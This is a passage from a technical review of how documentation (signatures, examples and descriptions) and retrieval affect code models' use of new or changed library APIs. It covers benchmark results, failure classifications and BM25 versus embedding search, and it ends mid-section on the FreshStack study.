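GPT-5-mini was given the usage examples when it wrote the *NovelAPIBench* tasks, so a task could easily resemble one of them. In 85% of the tasks, the reference solution used exactly the same named arguments as one of the examples.

To check how much this mattered, the researchers generated new examples that had played no part in writing or selecting the tasks. On the 1,617 tasks for which new examples were available, examples alone then scored 61.0% instead of 67.8%, still well ahead of source code (50.3%) and the signature (44.5%). The new examples probably still resemble the tasks to some degree, because they came from the same model and instructions as the old ones. A maintainer's own examples might be further from what a given programmer wants, which would reduce the advantage again.

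### When an existing function changes

Of the 856 functions, 688 were new and 168 had existed before with a different signature. Adding the signature to the examples raised the main model's pass rate from 61.2% to 71.4% for the changed functions, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for the new ones.

The Diffusers function `get_2d_sincos_pos_embed_from_grid`, which computes position codes for the patches of an image, shows why. It used to take two arguments and now takes a third, `output_type`, which selects the kind of array it returns. If the caller leaves it out, the function returns a NumPy array, as before. One task asks for a PyTorch array, so the call has to include `output_type='pt'`. The signature always lists the new argument, but an example can correctly leave it out. Such an example looks just like the old code, so it gives the model no information about the change.

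Signatures are also more useful on their own when the model already knows something about the function. With the signature alone, the main model solved 58.8% of tasks on changed functions but only 39.6% of those on new functions. On changed functions, the signature alone gave a pass rate 8 points higher than the freshly generated examples did, and adding it to those examples raised their pass rate by 15 points.

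The same pattern held for all six models, each tested on its own set of tasks that it had failed without help. The last two columns show the gain in points from adding the signature to the examples.

| Model | Signature | Examples | Both | All four parts | Added, new functions | Added, changed functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.0% | 67.2% | 69.5% | 71.4% | +1 | +10 |
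| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 57.6% | 79.7% | 82.9% | 84.2% | +2 | +8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 59.3% | 80.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% | +3 | +8 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 50.5% | 68.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% | +6 | +13 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 40.4% | 59.7% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 0 | +11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.6% | 33.4% | 39.5% | 39.7% | +4 | +13 |

The larger Qwen models score higher, but the order of the parts from most to least helpful is the same. All six models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a much stronger model might work out a correct call from the signature alone more often than these did.

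### Taking parts away

Chen and colleagues deleted the description, the parameter list or the example from every documentation page, reran the BM25 search, and gave the models the top five results.

Deleting the examples lowered pass rates by far the most. The larger Qwen model's pass rates on the four less common libraries fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. It had averaged 30% without documentation, so most of the benefit of retrieval disappeared. The four models lost 58–75% of their previous scores. Deleting the parameter list left scores level or very slightly higher, and deleting the description changed them by between +3% and −10%.

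Removing the examples did much of its damage by making the right page harder to find. With complete pages, BM25 put the right one among its first five results for at least 72% of tasks. Without the examples, none of the three search methods did so for more than 33%, because the requests consisted mostly of code and the pages no longer contained any. When Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave the larger Qwen model the correct page, deleting the example caused a smaller but still considerable loss, lowering pass rates from 79–90% to 56–84%.

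Even that figure flatters the examples, because deleting the example from these pages also deleted the answer.

### An example that does not fit the task

In the test on 133 Ivy functions, the example on the page differs from the task, which removes this advantage. The test also includes a fifth model, a 32-billion-weight Qwen that DeepSeek trained to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | No documentation | Whole page | Page without its example | Example only |
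|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56% | 83% | 84% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 79% | 83% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 41% | 69% | 80% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 44% | 66% | 78% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen 32B | 58% | 85% | 83% | 74% |

The two weakest models scored 11 and 12 points higher without the example. For the two 32-billion-parameter models, the difference was one or two tasks out of 133, which is too small to be meaningful. Chen and colleagues read through the failures and found that models often copied the example's arguments and overlooked how the task differed.

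Their example of this is `conv1d_transpose`. An ordinary convolution slides a short list of weights, called a filter, along a longer list of numbers and combines the two at each step. The transposed version works in the opposite direction and usually produces a longer list than its input. Its `padding` argument controls what happens at the ends. Under the usual convention, `'SAME'` makes the output as long as the input multiplied by the stride, or step size, while `'VALID'` keeps the extra values that extend past the end. With 28 input values, a stride of 2 and a filter of length 3, `'SAME'` gives 56 values and `'VALID'` gives 57.

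The model copied `'VALID'` from the example on the documentation page, but the task needed `'SAME'`. Both settings are legal, so the call doesn't look wrong. A careful reader could have worked out the right setting from the expected output in the prompt. When Chen and colleagues added more varied examples to the page, the model made the correct call.

This appears to contradict *NovelAPIBench*, where adding examples to the other three parts raised the main model's score from 60.7% to 71.4%. In the Ivy test, adding one example to the rest of the page lowered the average of the first four models from 81% to 74%. One difference is that *NovelAPIBench* supplies 2.5 examples per function on average, which can show which arguments vary, while a single example cannot show this. The *NovelAPIBench* examples are also closer to the tasks.

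The choice of library matters too. Ivy's functions mirror those of PyTorch and TensorFlow, which the models know well, so a signature and a few sentences are often enough. In the main deletion test, removing the examples also lowered results least for Ivy. Chen and colleagues had to use Ivy because it was the only one of their libraries with several examples for more than 100 functions. A badly matched example therefore probably does harm weaker models' results, but the finding that these models do better with no examples may not hold for a library unlike anything in their training.

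### When the documentation is wrong

Chen and colleagues also introduced errors into the pages. In some runs they changed the function's name in either the text or the example, by adding a prefix, so that `ivy.add` became `ivy.func_add`, or by substituting a synonym. In others they had GPT-4o add a nonexistent parameter or rename all the real ones, in the text only. The table shows how much each error changed the pass rate with five retrieved pages, as a percentage of the pass rate with correct pages, averaged over the four less common libraries.

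| Error | Qwen 32B | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix on the name, in the text | −3% | −3% | −8% | −3% |
| Prefix on the name, in the example | −5% | −37% | −13% | −37% |
| Synonym for the name, in the text | −11% | −14% | −12% | −7% |
| Synonym for the name, in the example | −5% | −3% | −8% | −13% |
| Invented parameter, in the text | −2% | −6% | −2% | −4% |
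| Renamed parameters, in the text | −13% | −14% | −10% | −5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models can tolerate mild errors in documentation, which is mostly true for errors in parameters. An invented parameter does little harm because the example shows a call that works without it. A renamed parameter often does none because Python lets a caller pass arguments by position, so the call fails only if the model writes the false name.

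The prefix in the example, however, lowered the scores of two of the four models by more than a third, presumably because `func_add` looks like a real function name and the model copies the whole line. The error can do less harm when a model remembers the library. On the popular Pandas library, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by only 1%, though it still lowered the smaller Qwen's by 20%. These tests were also lenient, since wherever the text was wrong, the example still contained the correct answer to the task. A wrong parameter name would probably do more harm on a page whose example showed a different task.

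Errors like these are common in documentation that people write for models. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer tools to language models through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard. It found 3,449 cases in which the description of a parameter did not match the tool's definition or code, and 3,093 in which the description omitted what the tool returns.

### What a maintainer should publish

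*NovelAPIBench* recommends that maintainers pair runnable examples with a clear signature and point out what has changed. Chen and colleagues recommend varied, correct examples. Maintainers can combine this advice by giving every function its full signature and several short examples that differ in the arguments affecting the result, and by running those examples before each release.

The evidence for pairing the signature with examples is good. In the *NovelAPIBench* tests, the two did about as well as all four parts together, with a difference of at most 2 points either way on the tasks that all six models had in common. The Ivy test also supports keeping the signature, since all five models lost between 4 and 11 points when they had only the mismatched example. Chen and colleagues' finding that the parameter list is dispensable does not contradict this, because they left the signature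 at the top of the description when they deleted the list.

Some systems now select parts of the documentation automatically. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes one that reduces each retrieved page to import lines and short runnable examples, discarding the explanatory text. This should lose little for a new function, but if a function has recently gained an argument, the discarded text may contain the only mention of the change.

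The case for varied examples is weaker. It rests on the repair of one function, `conv1d_transpose`, and on the weaker models' tendency to copy, which variety should make harder. Writing varied examples takes work, and most functions in Chen and colleagues' four libraries had only one example each. But clearer documentation helps people too. In *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries* (2025), several models failed on ParShift, a little-known library for analysing conversations. The researchers attributed the failures partly to its documentation, which had also confused them when they wrote the prompt. They plan to give it a clearer structure and more explicit examples.

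Neither study tested a page with a note on what changed, as seaborn's has for `bw`. Such a note would probably help, since signatures improved results on changed functions, and a maintainer can write one in a single line. Examples on their own also have a limit that better writing may not remove. With all four kinds of information, the main *NovelAPIBench* model solved 86% of the tasks that needed one simple call, but only 44% of those that needed the call within a longer program. The advantage of examples over signatures was 30 points on the simple calls and 14 on the longer programs.

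## How are the failures classified?

A wrong answer seldom shows why it is wrong. The search may have missed the right page, the model may have had the page and ignored or misread it, or the mistake may be in code unrelated to the library. Each problem needs a different fix, so several groups have tried to tell them apart. Some rerun the same task under different conditions, and others sort the faulty code into categories.

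### Running each task three times

Experimenters can classify failures without judging the code if they compare a model's results on the same task without documentation, with the retrieved pages, and with only the correct page (the oracle condition). A model may fail with the retrieved pages but pass with only the correct one. If the retrieved pages didn't include the correct one, the search caused the failure. If they did, the other pages probably distracted the model. If the model fails even with only the correct page, a better search would not help.

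Chen and colleagues did this for all 1,017 tasks from their four less common libraries. Retrieval rescued 47% of the tasks for the larger Qwen model, 44.9% with the right page among the five retrieved and 2.2% without it. The model still failed 270 tasks with retrieval. A flow chart in the paper shows how it did on these when given only the correct page, and gives the corresponding figures for DeepSeek's smaller model.

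| Right page among the five? | Correct page alone | Likely cause | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Passes | Search | 120 (11.8%) | 141 (13.9%) |
| Yes | Passes | Distraction by the other pages | 54 (5.3%) | 115 (11.3%) |
| Yes | Fails | Use of the page, or the page itself | 69 (6.8%) | 118 (11.6%) |
| No | Fails | Search and use | 27 (2.7%) | 33 (3.2%) |
| All failures with retrieval | | | 270 (26.5%) | 407 (40.0%) |

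Failed searches are the largest single cause for both models, but they account for less than half of the failures. The DeepSeek model failed 137 more tasks than Qwen, and failures where the right page was in the prompt make up 110 of the difference.

In one distraction case, the task needed `starts_with`, a Polars function that tests how a piece of text begins. BM25 returned its page along with the page for `ends_with` and three other pages, and Qwen called `ends_with`. Given only the right page, Qwen solved the task. Chen and colleagues write that this kind of confusion causes most of the failures in which the right page was present, but the share in their chart appears to be somewhat under half. Removing the other pages fixed 54 of Qwen's 123 such failures and 115 of DeepSeek's 233. In the remaining cases the model also failed with the right page alone, so distraction cannot explain all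 of these failures.

Retrieval also made Qwen fail 42 tasks (4.1%) that it had solved from memory. In 34 of the 42, the search had not found the right page, so irrelevant pages caused most of these failures. Some of these tasks also count as search failures in the table, because Qwen solved them when it was given the right page.

The pattern of passes is good evidence about the cause of a failure, but not proof. Qwen passed 32 tasks when given five pages but failed them when given only the correct page, which we wouldn't expect if the correct page were always the best input. A neighbouring page may have contained a more useful example, or the model may have been lucky.

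The retrieval test in *NovelAPIBench* allows a similar calculation. Its main model solved 71.4% of the tasks when given everything about the right function, and 51.0% when a search had to find the same material. The search returned at least some text about the right function for 77% of the tasks. On those, the model solved 65.3% with search and 74.7% with the complete material. On the other 23%, it solved 1.9% with search and 60.1% with the complete material. Missed searches therefore account for about 13 of the 20 lost points, and the other 7 come from tasks where the search found at least some of the right text. Distraction is not the only possible cause of those 7, since the search often returned only part of a function's documentation.

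### Where the call goes wrong

Reruns locate a failure but do not describe the mistake, so *NovelAPIBench* gives every failed answer one of six labels. The table shows how often each label occurred on 348 of its tasks, first without documentation and then with all four kinds of information.

| Label | Meaning | No documentation | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong API | The code calls a different function, contains a home-made version, or makes no call | 79.0% | 9.5% |
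| Wrong import | The code names the right function, but Python cannot find it there | 11.8% | 3.7% |
| Wrong syntax | The code is not valid Python | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Wrong parameter | The function rejects the arguments, for instance an unknown name | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Wrong shape or type | The function accepts the argument names but rejects the data | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Wrong logic | The surrounding code is at fault, or the accepted call does not do what the reference call does | 1.7% | 10.6% |
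| (Passed) | | 0.3% | 71.3% |

A typical wrong-parameter failure is passing `axis=1` to SciPy's `black_tophat`, which has no `axis` parameter. In a typical wrong-logic failure, the model called a new pandas function correctly but then tried to select table columns using the set that the function returned, which pandas does not allow.

Each answer gets only one label, so a rise in one kind of error can be a sign of progress on another. Wrong logic became six times as common when the model had documentation, but the documentation did not make the model's logic worse. A program that calls the wrong function fails before its other faults can appear. Wrong function calls hide parameter errors in the same way. On the full set of 1,670 tasks, giving the model just the function's name cut wrong-API errors from 83.1% of tasks to 41.9%, but many of the answers that now had the right function had the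 wrong arguments. Parameter errors stood at 19.4% with the name alone and fell to 6.6% when the parameter list was added.

The labels also describe individual answers, since the same task can fail in different ways. When the researchers collected five answers to each task, 38% to 53% of the tasks with any failure had failures of more than one kind, depending on the information supplied.

### Ignoring the change, or failing to apply it

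The labels in *When LLMs Lag Behind* cover a narrower situation, in which the prompt describes how a function changed and the model still gets it wrong. The researchers first asked whether the model tried to use the change and, if it did, why the code failed to run. They applied the labels to the 2,970 answers from their most helpful prompt, which supplied full documentation and told the models to reason first and check their work. In 195 of these answers the model ignored the change, and in 781 it tried to use the change but the code did not run.

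| Stage | Label | Meaning | Share of that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change ignored (195) | Omission | The code takes no notice of the new function or parameter | 42.1% |
| | Old API usage | The code uses only what the change was meant to replace | 16.4% |
| | Mixed API usage | Old and new appear side by side | 12.3% |
| | Hallucination, other | The code has nothing to do with the change, or fits no label | 29.2% together |
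| Code does not run (781) | Wrong parameters | Wrong names, types or order, or a missing argument | 26.6% |
| | Hallucinated behaviour | The code assumes that the function does something it does not | 16% |
| | Incompatible context, missing setup | The data or the preparation around the call is wrong | 9.5% together |
| | Not update related | Typing mistakes, syntax errors and the like | 47.9% |

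The 42.1% for omission is a share of the 195 answers that ignored the change, so omission affected fewer than 3% of all answers. Nearly half of the 195 came from the two smallest of the eleven models, which have 1.3 and 1.5 billion weights, and only three came from GPT-4o mini. Of the 195, 173 concerned existing functions that had been modified, typically by a change to one parameter. Another 19 concerned new functions, where the most common mistake was making up a function that does not exist (63% of cases).

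Omission and old API usage can look alike. In the paper's example of omission, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to use `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy added in 2024. The model instead called the older `numpy.unique` and used the new name for a variable. This looks like old API usage, but it counts as omission because the new function did not replace the old one.

### Looking the answer up

Cipollone and colleagues classified answers using the tables they had built for *LibEvoBench*, which record what existed in each version of a library, so no judgement was needed. An answer is correct if it matches the function the original programmer used. It is invalid if it names a different function that exists in that version, anachronistic if the function exists only in other versions, and unknown if the function exists in none of the versions the group examined. Parameters get the same labels,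 except invalid. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models on PyTorch functions that changed between versions.

| Task | Model | Correct | Invalid | Anachronistic | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing call | GPT-4.1 | 62.9% | 20.1% | 0.1% | 15.6% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 90.4% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Name a function from its description | GPT-4.1 | 60.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 29.3% |
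| | GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| List a function's parameters | GPT-4.1 | 61.5% | n/a | 11.5% | 27.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 87.1% | n/a | 6.3% | 6.5% |

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models mostly confuse real functions with each other and seldom invent them. This holds when the models fill in a missing call, probably because the surrounding code steers them towards functions that exist. When they had to name a PyTorch function from its description, most models invented names more often than they confused real ones, and GPT-4.1 did so about three times as often.

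Version confusion occurs almost entirely in parameters. Few PyTorch functions are removed between releases, so an old function name is usually still valid, but argument lists are more likely to change. Parameters from the wrong version are common only when a model has to list all of a function's parameters. In an ordinary call, the model leaves out uncertain ones, and the rate falls to around 1%.

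### Which part of the system failed

General schemes for RAG follow the path of the documents and take less interest in the answer. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, drew up an early and much-used list from three case studies of question-answering systems:

- missing content: no document in the collection holds the answer
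- missed the top-ranked documents: the right document exists, but ranks too low to be returned
- not in context: the system retrieves the document but drops it before building the prompt
- not extracted: the answer is in the prompt, but the model fails to pick it out
- wrong format: the model ignores an instruction about the form of the answer
- incorrect specificity: the answer is too general or too detailed for the person asking
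- incomplete: the answer leaves out information that was in the prompt

The first three points would all count as search failures in the reruns above, but the distinction affects how to fix them. An owner can fix missing content only by adding documents, whereas a better retriever or a longer list of results may fix a low ranking. The last four points are much too coarse for code, because nearly every label in *NovelAPIBench* would fall under "not extracted".

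### One error under every scheme

GPT-4o-mini's seaborn call, which used `bw=1.5` for version 0.13.0, failed the test that Misra and colleagues wrote, but the other schemes would classify it differently. Under *NovelAPIBench*'s rules it would not be a wrong parameter, because seaborn accepts the argument. It would be wrong logic if the test compared its arguments with those of the reference call. It might also pass, because many of the benchmark's tests compare only what the functions return, and both calls return the same kind of plot object.

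*When LLMs Lag Behind* would classify code that uses seaborn's deprecated `bw` parameter as old API usage, or as omission, because the code ignores an updated parameter. Both labels assume that the prompt described the change. *LibEvoBench* does not cover seaborn, but its method would probably mark `bw` as correct, because it checks only whether the parameter is in the function's signature, and seaborn 0.13.0 keeps it there.

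The code alone is not enough to classify the error, even with the reruns and Barnett's list. If a retriever had supplied the new `violinplot` page and the model still wrote `bw`, this would be an extraction failure. If the page had ranked sixth in a system that returns five pages, the same line of code would result from a search failure.

The table matches the categories. The fit is approximate, since the definitions overlap.

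| Problem | *NovelAPIBench* | *When LLMs Lag Behind* | Cipollone and colleagues | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page on the function exists | None | None | None | Missing content |
| The page never reaches the model | None | None | None | Missed the top-ranked documents, or not in context |
| Real function, but the wrong one | Wrong API | Omission | Invalid | Not extracted |
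| Invented function | Wrong API | Hallucination | Unknown | Not extracted |
| Function from another version | Wrong API | Old or mixed API usage | Anachronistic | Not extracted |
| Right function, wrong location | Wrong import | Missing setup | None | Not extracted |
| Invented parameter | Wrong parameter | Wrong parameters | Unknown | Not extracted |
| Necessary argument left out | Wrong parameter or wrong logic | Omission or wrong parameters | None | Incomplete |
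| Permitted but unsuitable value | Wrong logic | None if the code runs | None | Not extracted |
| Data in the wrong form | Wrong shape or type | Incompatible context | None | None |
| Result of the call misused | Wrong logic | Hallucinated behaviour | None | Not extracted |
| Mistake elsewhere in the program | Wrong logic or wrong syntax | Not update related | None | None |
| Seaborn's `bw` | Wrong logic, or a pass | Old API usage or omission | Correct | Not extracted, if the page was in the prompt |

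### How far to trust the labels

The rerun results and the *LibEvoBench* labels are computed, so anyone repeating the work would get the same ones, but they are not necessarily correct. *LibEvoBench* leaves 3.4% of its table entries undecided because the documentation and the installed library disagree. It also counts a function as absent if it has disappeared from the documentation, even if it still works.

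In *NovelAPIBench*, simple rules classify the easiest cases, such as invalid syntax, and GPT-5-mini classifies the rest from the code and the end of the error message. Two people independently labelled the same 61 failures and agreed on 90% of them. The automatic labels agreed with each person about 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.80 to 0.81. The most important label, wrong API, is reliable. One annotator agreed with 95% of the cases the classifier gave that label, and the classifier missed none of the cases that annotator gave it. The labels for wrong import and wrong shape or type are less reliable, with only 69% and 65% confirmed, but both categories are small, so these errors don't change the overall pattern.

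The evidence for the labels in *When LLMs Lag Behind* is weaker. GPT-5-mini assigned all of them, and the researchers checked 50 by hand and found 45 right, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The judge's earlier decision, whether an answer adopted the change at all, was 91.4% accurate on 1,000 answers. But only 6.6% of the answers in the failure analysis counted as ignoring the change, which is less than the judge's error rate of 8.6%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the checked sample may have been harder than the final answers. Still, some of the 195 answers counted as ignoring the change are probably mistakes by the judge, so the percentages for each type of failure among them are less certain than their decimal places imply.

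### Failures that get no label

Most of these schemes miss code that runs but does the wrong thing. *When LLMs Lag Behind* counts an answer as fully correct if it adopts the change and runs, whatever it computes, so a `conv1d_transpose` call whose only fault was the wrong padding would pass. *NovelAPIBench* is stricter because it compares the model's call with the reference call, but it does not compare the program's final output. For 13% of the tasks that reached its last round of checks, no useful comparison was possible, and the test checked only that the program used the function.

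*LibEvoBench* also has no label for missing arguments, because it labels only the parameters that a model writes. When GPT-4.1 filled in the arguments of PyTorch functions whose signatures had changed, 95.5% of the parameters it wrote were correct, but it supplied only 84.0% of those the original programmer had used.

A scheme can also record a failure for code that may work. With full documentation, the main *NovelAPIBench* model wrote its own version of the function in 24 of the 348 tasks. Some of those versions may have worked, but the test rejects them all.

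Outdated code that still works is the hardest failure to catch. A lookup can catch an old function once the maintainers have removed it from the documentation, and a judge that has read a description of the change can catch an old parameter. Without that description, only a test written by someone who already knew about the change can catch an old parameter that is still in the signature, such as `bw`.

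## Why does the search return the wrong documentation?

Chen and colleagues, Misra and colleagues, and *NovelAPIBench* all ensured that their indexes contained the right pages, so when a search failed, it was because the retriever had ranked other pages higher. A retriever scores each page by how closely it resembles the request, not by whether it describes the function the task needs. It compares either words or vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, and each method has its own weaknesses.

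### Matching words

BM25 came out of research on document search in the 1970s and 1980s, and search engines still use it widely. It goes through the words of the request and adds something to a page's score for each one that the page also contains:

score(d, q) = Σ IDF(w) · f(w, d) · (k₁ + 1) / (f(w, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)), summed over the words w in the request q

IDF(w) = ln(1 + (N − n(w) + 0.5) / (n(w) + 0.5))

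Here f(w, d) is the number of times the word w occurs on page d, |d| is the length of the page in words, and L is the average page length. N is the number of pages, and n(w) is the number that contain the word. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for a word that few pages contain and close to zero for one that nearly all of them contain. The constant k₁, often 1.2, limits the effect of repetition, so a word can never add more than k₁ + 1 times its IDF to the score, however often it occurs. The constant b, usually 0.75, lowers the scores of long pages, which contain more words of every kind.

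Take an invented library with only three pages:

- `starts_with`: check whether text starts with a prefix
- `ends_with`: check whether text ends with a suffix
- `strip`: remove spaces from text

The pages have eight, eight and five words, an average of seven, if each function's name counts as one word. Suppose the request is "check whether text starts with Dr". The word "text" is on all three pages, so its IDF is 0.13. The words "check", "whether" and "with" are on two pages and have an IDF of 0.47 each, while "starts" is on one page and has an IDF of 0.98. No page contains "Dr", so it adds nothing. On an eight-word page, the rest of the formula multiplies each matching word's IDF by 0.945. The score of `starts_with` is 0.945 × (3 × 0.47 + 0.13 + 0.98) = 2.38. The table also shows a second request, which asks for the same thing in other words.

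| Request | `starts_with` | `ends_with` | `strip` |
|---|---|---|---|
| check whether text starts with Dr | 2.38 | 1.46 | 0.15 |
| find names beginning with Dr | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

The only word the second request shares with the right page is "with", which is also on the wrong page, so the two pages tie and their order is arbitrary. Many search programs discard very common words such as "with" before scoring. In those programs, all three pages would score zero.

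Programmers describe what they want in terms of their own problem (names, doctors), while API pages describe what a function does to any input, so the two share fewer words than one might expect. Even when the wording matches well, as in the first request, the page for a nearly identical function ranks second because it differs by only a word or two. A prompt with five pages then includes both. This happened in the Polars task where Qwen called `ends_with` although BM25 had also returned the page for `starts_with`.

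### Comparing vectors

Embedding search can find a page that has no words in common with the request. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the request about doctors' names gets the vector (0.6, 0.8), `starts_with` gets (0.8, 0.6), `ends_with` gets (0.28, 0.96) and `strip` gets (0.96, −0.28). All four have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products, which is 0.96 for `starts_with`, 0.94 for `ends_with` and 0.35 for `strip`.

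Developers train the embedding network to give similar vectors to texts that belong together, which is why "beginning" is near "starts". The same training tends to give very similar functions nearly identical vectors, because their descriptions are alike and people call them in similar code. In the example, the right page scores 0.02 higher, and a slightly different wording could reverse the order.

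Compression adds to the difficulty, because the network has to fit a text of any length into a vector of fixed size (*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, 2026). A changed default value in a long page may barely affect that vector. The search in *NovelAPIBench* also lost information through truncation. The researchers cut the material about each function into pieces of up to 512 words, but their embedding model, BGE-small, reads only the first 512 tokens of a text, so the vector of a longer piece reflected only its opening lines. Half of the pieces exceeded the limit, and 81% did when the index held all four kinds of information.

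### How often the right page turns up

Chen and colleagues compared BM25 with two embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the open model gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which had done well on a public leaderboard. The table gives Recall@5 for each method.

| Tasks | BM25 | OpenAI | GTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polars | 83% | 47% | 13% |
| Ibis | 72% | 67% | 27% |
| GeoPandas | 89% | 35% | 22% |
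| Ivy | 83% | 40% | 13% |
| 133 Ivy functions, different example on the page | 39% | 39% | 11% |
| Polars, request in plain words | 31% | not tested | not tested |

BM25 performs much better in the first four rows. Chen and colleagues suggest that matching code literally works better than comparing compressed meanings, since code is short and exact. That is probably part of the reason, but these pages also still contained the examples from which the tasks came, and BM25 is very good at spotting copied lines. In the fifth row, where the example on the page differs from the task, its recall on Ivy drops to less than half. The OpenAI model's recall barely changes, from 40% to 39%, which suggests that the copied lines never helped it much. The comparison is approximate because the fifth row covers 133 functions and the fourth covers 238. Returning more pages improves recall only gradually. Both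 methods found the right page for half of those 133 tasks with ten results, and for between 61% and 67% with twenty.

Deleting the examples from the pages reversed the ranking. BM25 then found the right page for 2% to 8% of tasks and the OpenAI model for 21% to 33%. BM25's advantage therefore depends on the page containing code that looks like the programmer's code.

Among searches over complete pages, requests in plain words did worst, with BM25 finding the right Polars page for 31% of them. Even that figure may be too high, because GPT-4o wrote the requests after being given the whole documentation page and may well have borrowed some of its vocabulary, which a programmer who has never seen the page cannot do. Descriptions mattered most for these requests, and deleting them halved recall to 15%. Deleting the parameter lists cut it to 23%. Deleting the examples raised recall slightly, to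 33%, but the pass rate fell from 43% to 28% because the pages were less useful for writing code. Examples also help the search when the query is code, so a page needs both a description and examples to be found by both kinds of query.

Misra and colleagues used the same OpenAI model for *GitChameleon 2.0*. Recall was about 50%, and precision, the share of returned pages that were relevant, was about 42%. Most problems have only one or two relevant pages and the search returned three, so even a perfect search would have reached only about 54% precision. The two figures are not quite consistent, because with recall at 50%, precision could not exceed about 36% if each search returned three different pages. Some results were perhaps pieces of the same page, and it is safer to treat both figures as rough.

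Chen and colleagues searched one library at a time, with only 119 to 330 pages each. A company that indexes all its dependencies will have far more pages, which may hurt embedding search more than word matching. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier work in which wrong results accumulated faster with embeddings than with word matching as the index grew.

### What the search costs

The main model's score in *NovelAPIBench* fell from 71.4% to 51.0% when a search had to supply the documentation, a loss of about 341 of the 1,670 tasks. Roughly a third of that loss came on tasks where the search had found at least part of the right material. Each search query was the task description followed by the surrounding code.

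When the search succeeded, the model's pass rate fell less for functions that were easy to find. The researchers selected 960 tasks for which the search had found the right function with all four versions of the index: signatures only, signatures with descriptions, signatures with examples, and everything. The pass rate on these tasks fell by only 6.4 points, or about 61 tasks, which is nearly a fifth of the total loss.

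In 332 of the other 710 tasks, searching the complete index returned something about the right function, but searching one of the other indexes did not. The paper gives figures for all 1,292 successful searches and all 378 failed ones, so a full breakdown is possible.

| Search of the complete index | Tasks | Loss in points | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the function, as did the other three indexes | 960 | 6.4 | about 61 |
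| Found the function, but another index missed it | 332 | about 18 | about 60 |
| Missed the function | 378 | 58.2 | about 220 |
| All | 1,670 | 20.4 | about 341 |

Scores fell by nearly three times as many points on the 332 borderline tasks as on the 960 easy ones. When a function was hard to find, the search may often have returned only part of its material, such as the end of the source code, without the signature or the examples.

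On the 960 easy tasks, the loss also depended on what the index held. There was no loss with only signatures and descriptions (the change was +0.1 points), but there was a loss of 6.6 points with signatures and examples. Other functions' examples might be more distracting than their descriptions, since a model can copy an example whole. Another possible explanation is that the material with examples was longer and was retrieved in more fragments.

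Recall also depends on what is indexed. Searching an index of examples found the right function for 77.9% of tasks, compared with 69.7% for descriptions, 62.0% for signatures and 58.0% for source code. Indexing all four together did not help (77.4%). The examples probably did better partly because they resemble the tasks.

### The right function from the wrong release

A search can also return the right function's page from the wrong version of the library. It is hard to tell from recall figures how often this happens. Misra and colleagues indexed pages for several versions of many libraries, but their recall figure does not separate wrong-version pages from other misses.

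Neither BM25 nor embedding search is well equipped to tell versions of the same page apart. Suppose an index holds seaborn's old and new pages for `violinplot`. Both contain "violin" and "bandwidth", and an embedding network will give them nearly the same vector. The version number in the request helps BM25 only if the page prints that number. Seaborn's new page happens to include 0.13.0, in a note that `bw` has been deprecated since that release. A programmer still on an older release would get no such help unless each page included its own version number.

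A small difference in a name can break a program. One problem in *GitChameleon 2.0* asks for a function that decodes a byte string with version 3.0.0 of LightGBM, a machine-learning library. A coding agent tried to call `decode`, which does not exist in that release, instead of `decode_string`. The agent made that mistake without seeing a misleading page, but a page from another release could easily lead a model to make a similar one.

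Searching the open web can also fail to find the right documentation. In another problem, the coding assistant Zencoder had to compute a Bessel function, a standard function in physics, with PyTorch 1.10. It searched the web several times for confirmation that `torch.special.i0` exists in that release and found none. It then wrote the function by hand, using an approximation that was too inaccurate for large inputs, and failed a test that the built-in function would have passed.

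The most direct remedy is to filter pages by release instead of relying on similarity to find the right one. The owner of an index can label each page with its release and discard pages from other releases before scoring the rest. The library version a program has installed is normally on record, so the filter can use that. This requires storing the documentation of every release still in use, and Cipollone and colleagues found projects lagging well behind the latest releases.

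### Better questions and a second look

In *FreshStack*, Thakur, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested search on 672 programmers' questions with accepted answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The questions concern LangChain (for building programs around language models), Yolo (for recognising objects in images), Laravel and Angular (both for building websites) and Godot (a game engine). For each tool, they split files from four to ten code repositories into 25,000 to 117,000 searchable pieces. GPT-4o broke each accepted answer into its essential facts, usually three or four, and judged which pieces supported which fact.

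The table shows the share of these facts that the first 20 results covered. "Combined" means that the researchers added the scores of BM25 and three embedding models.

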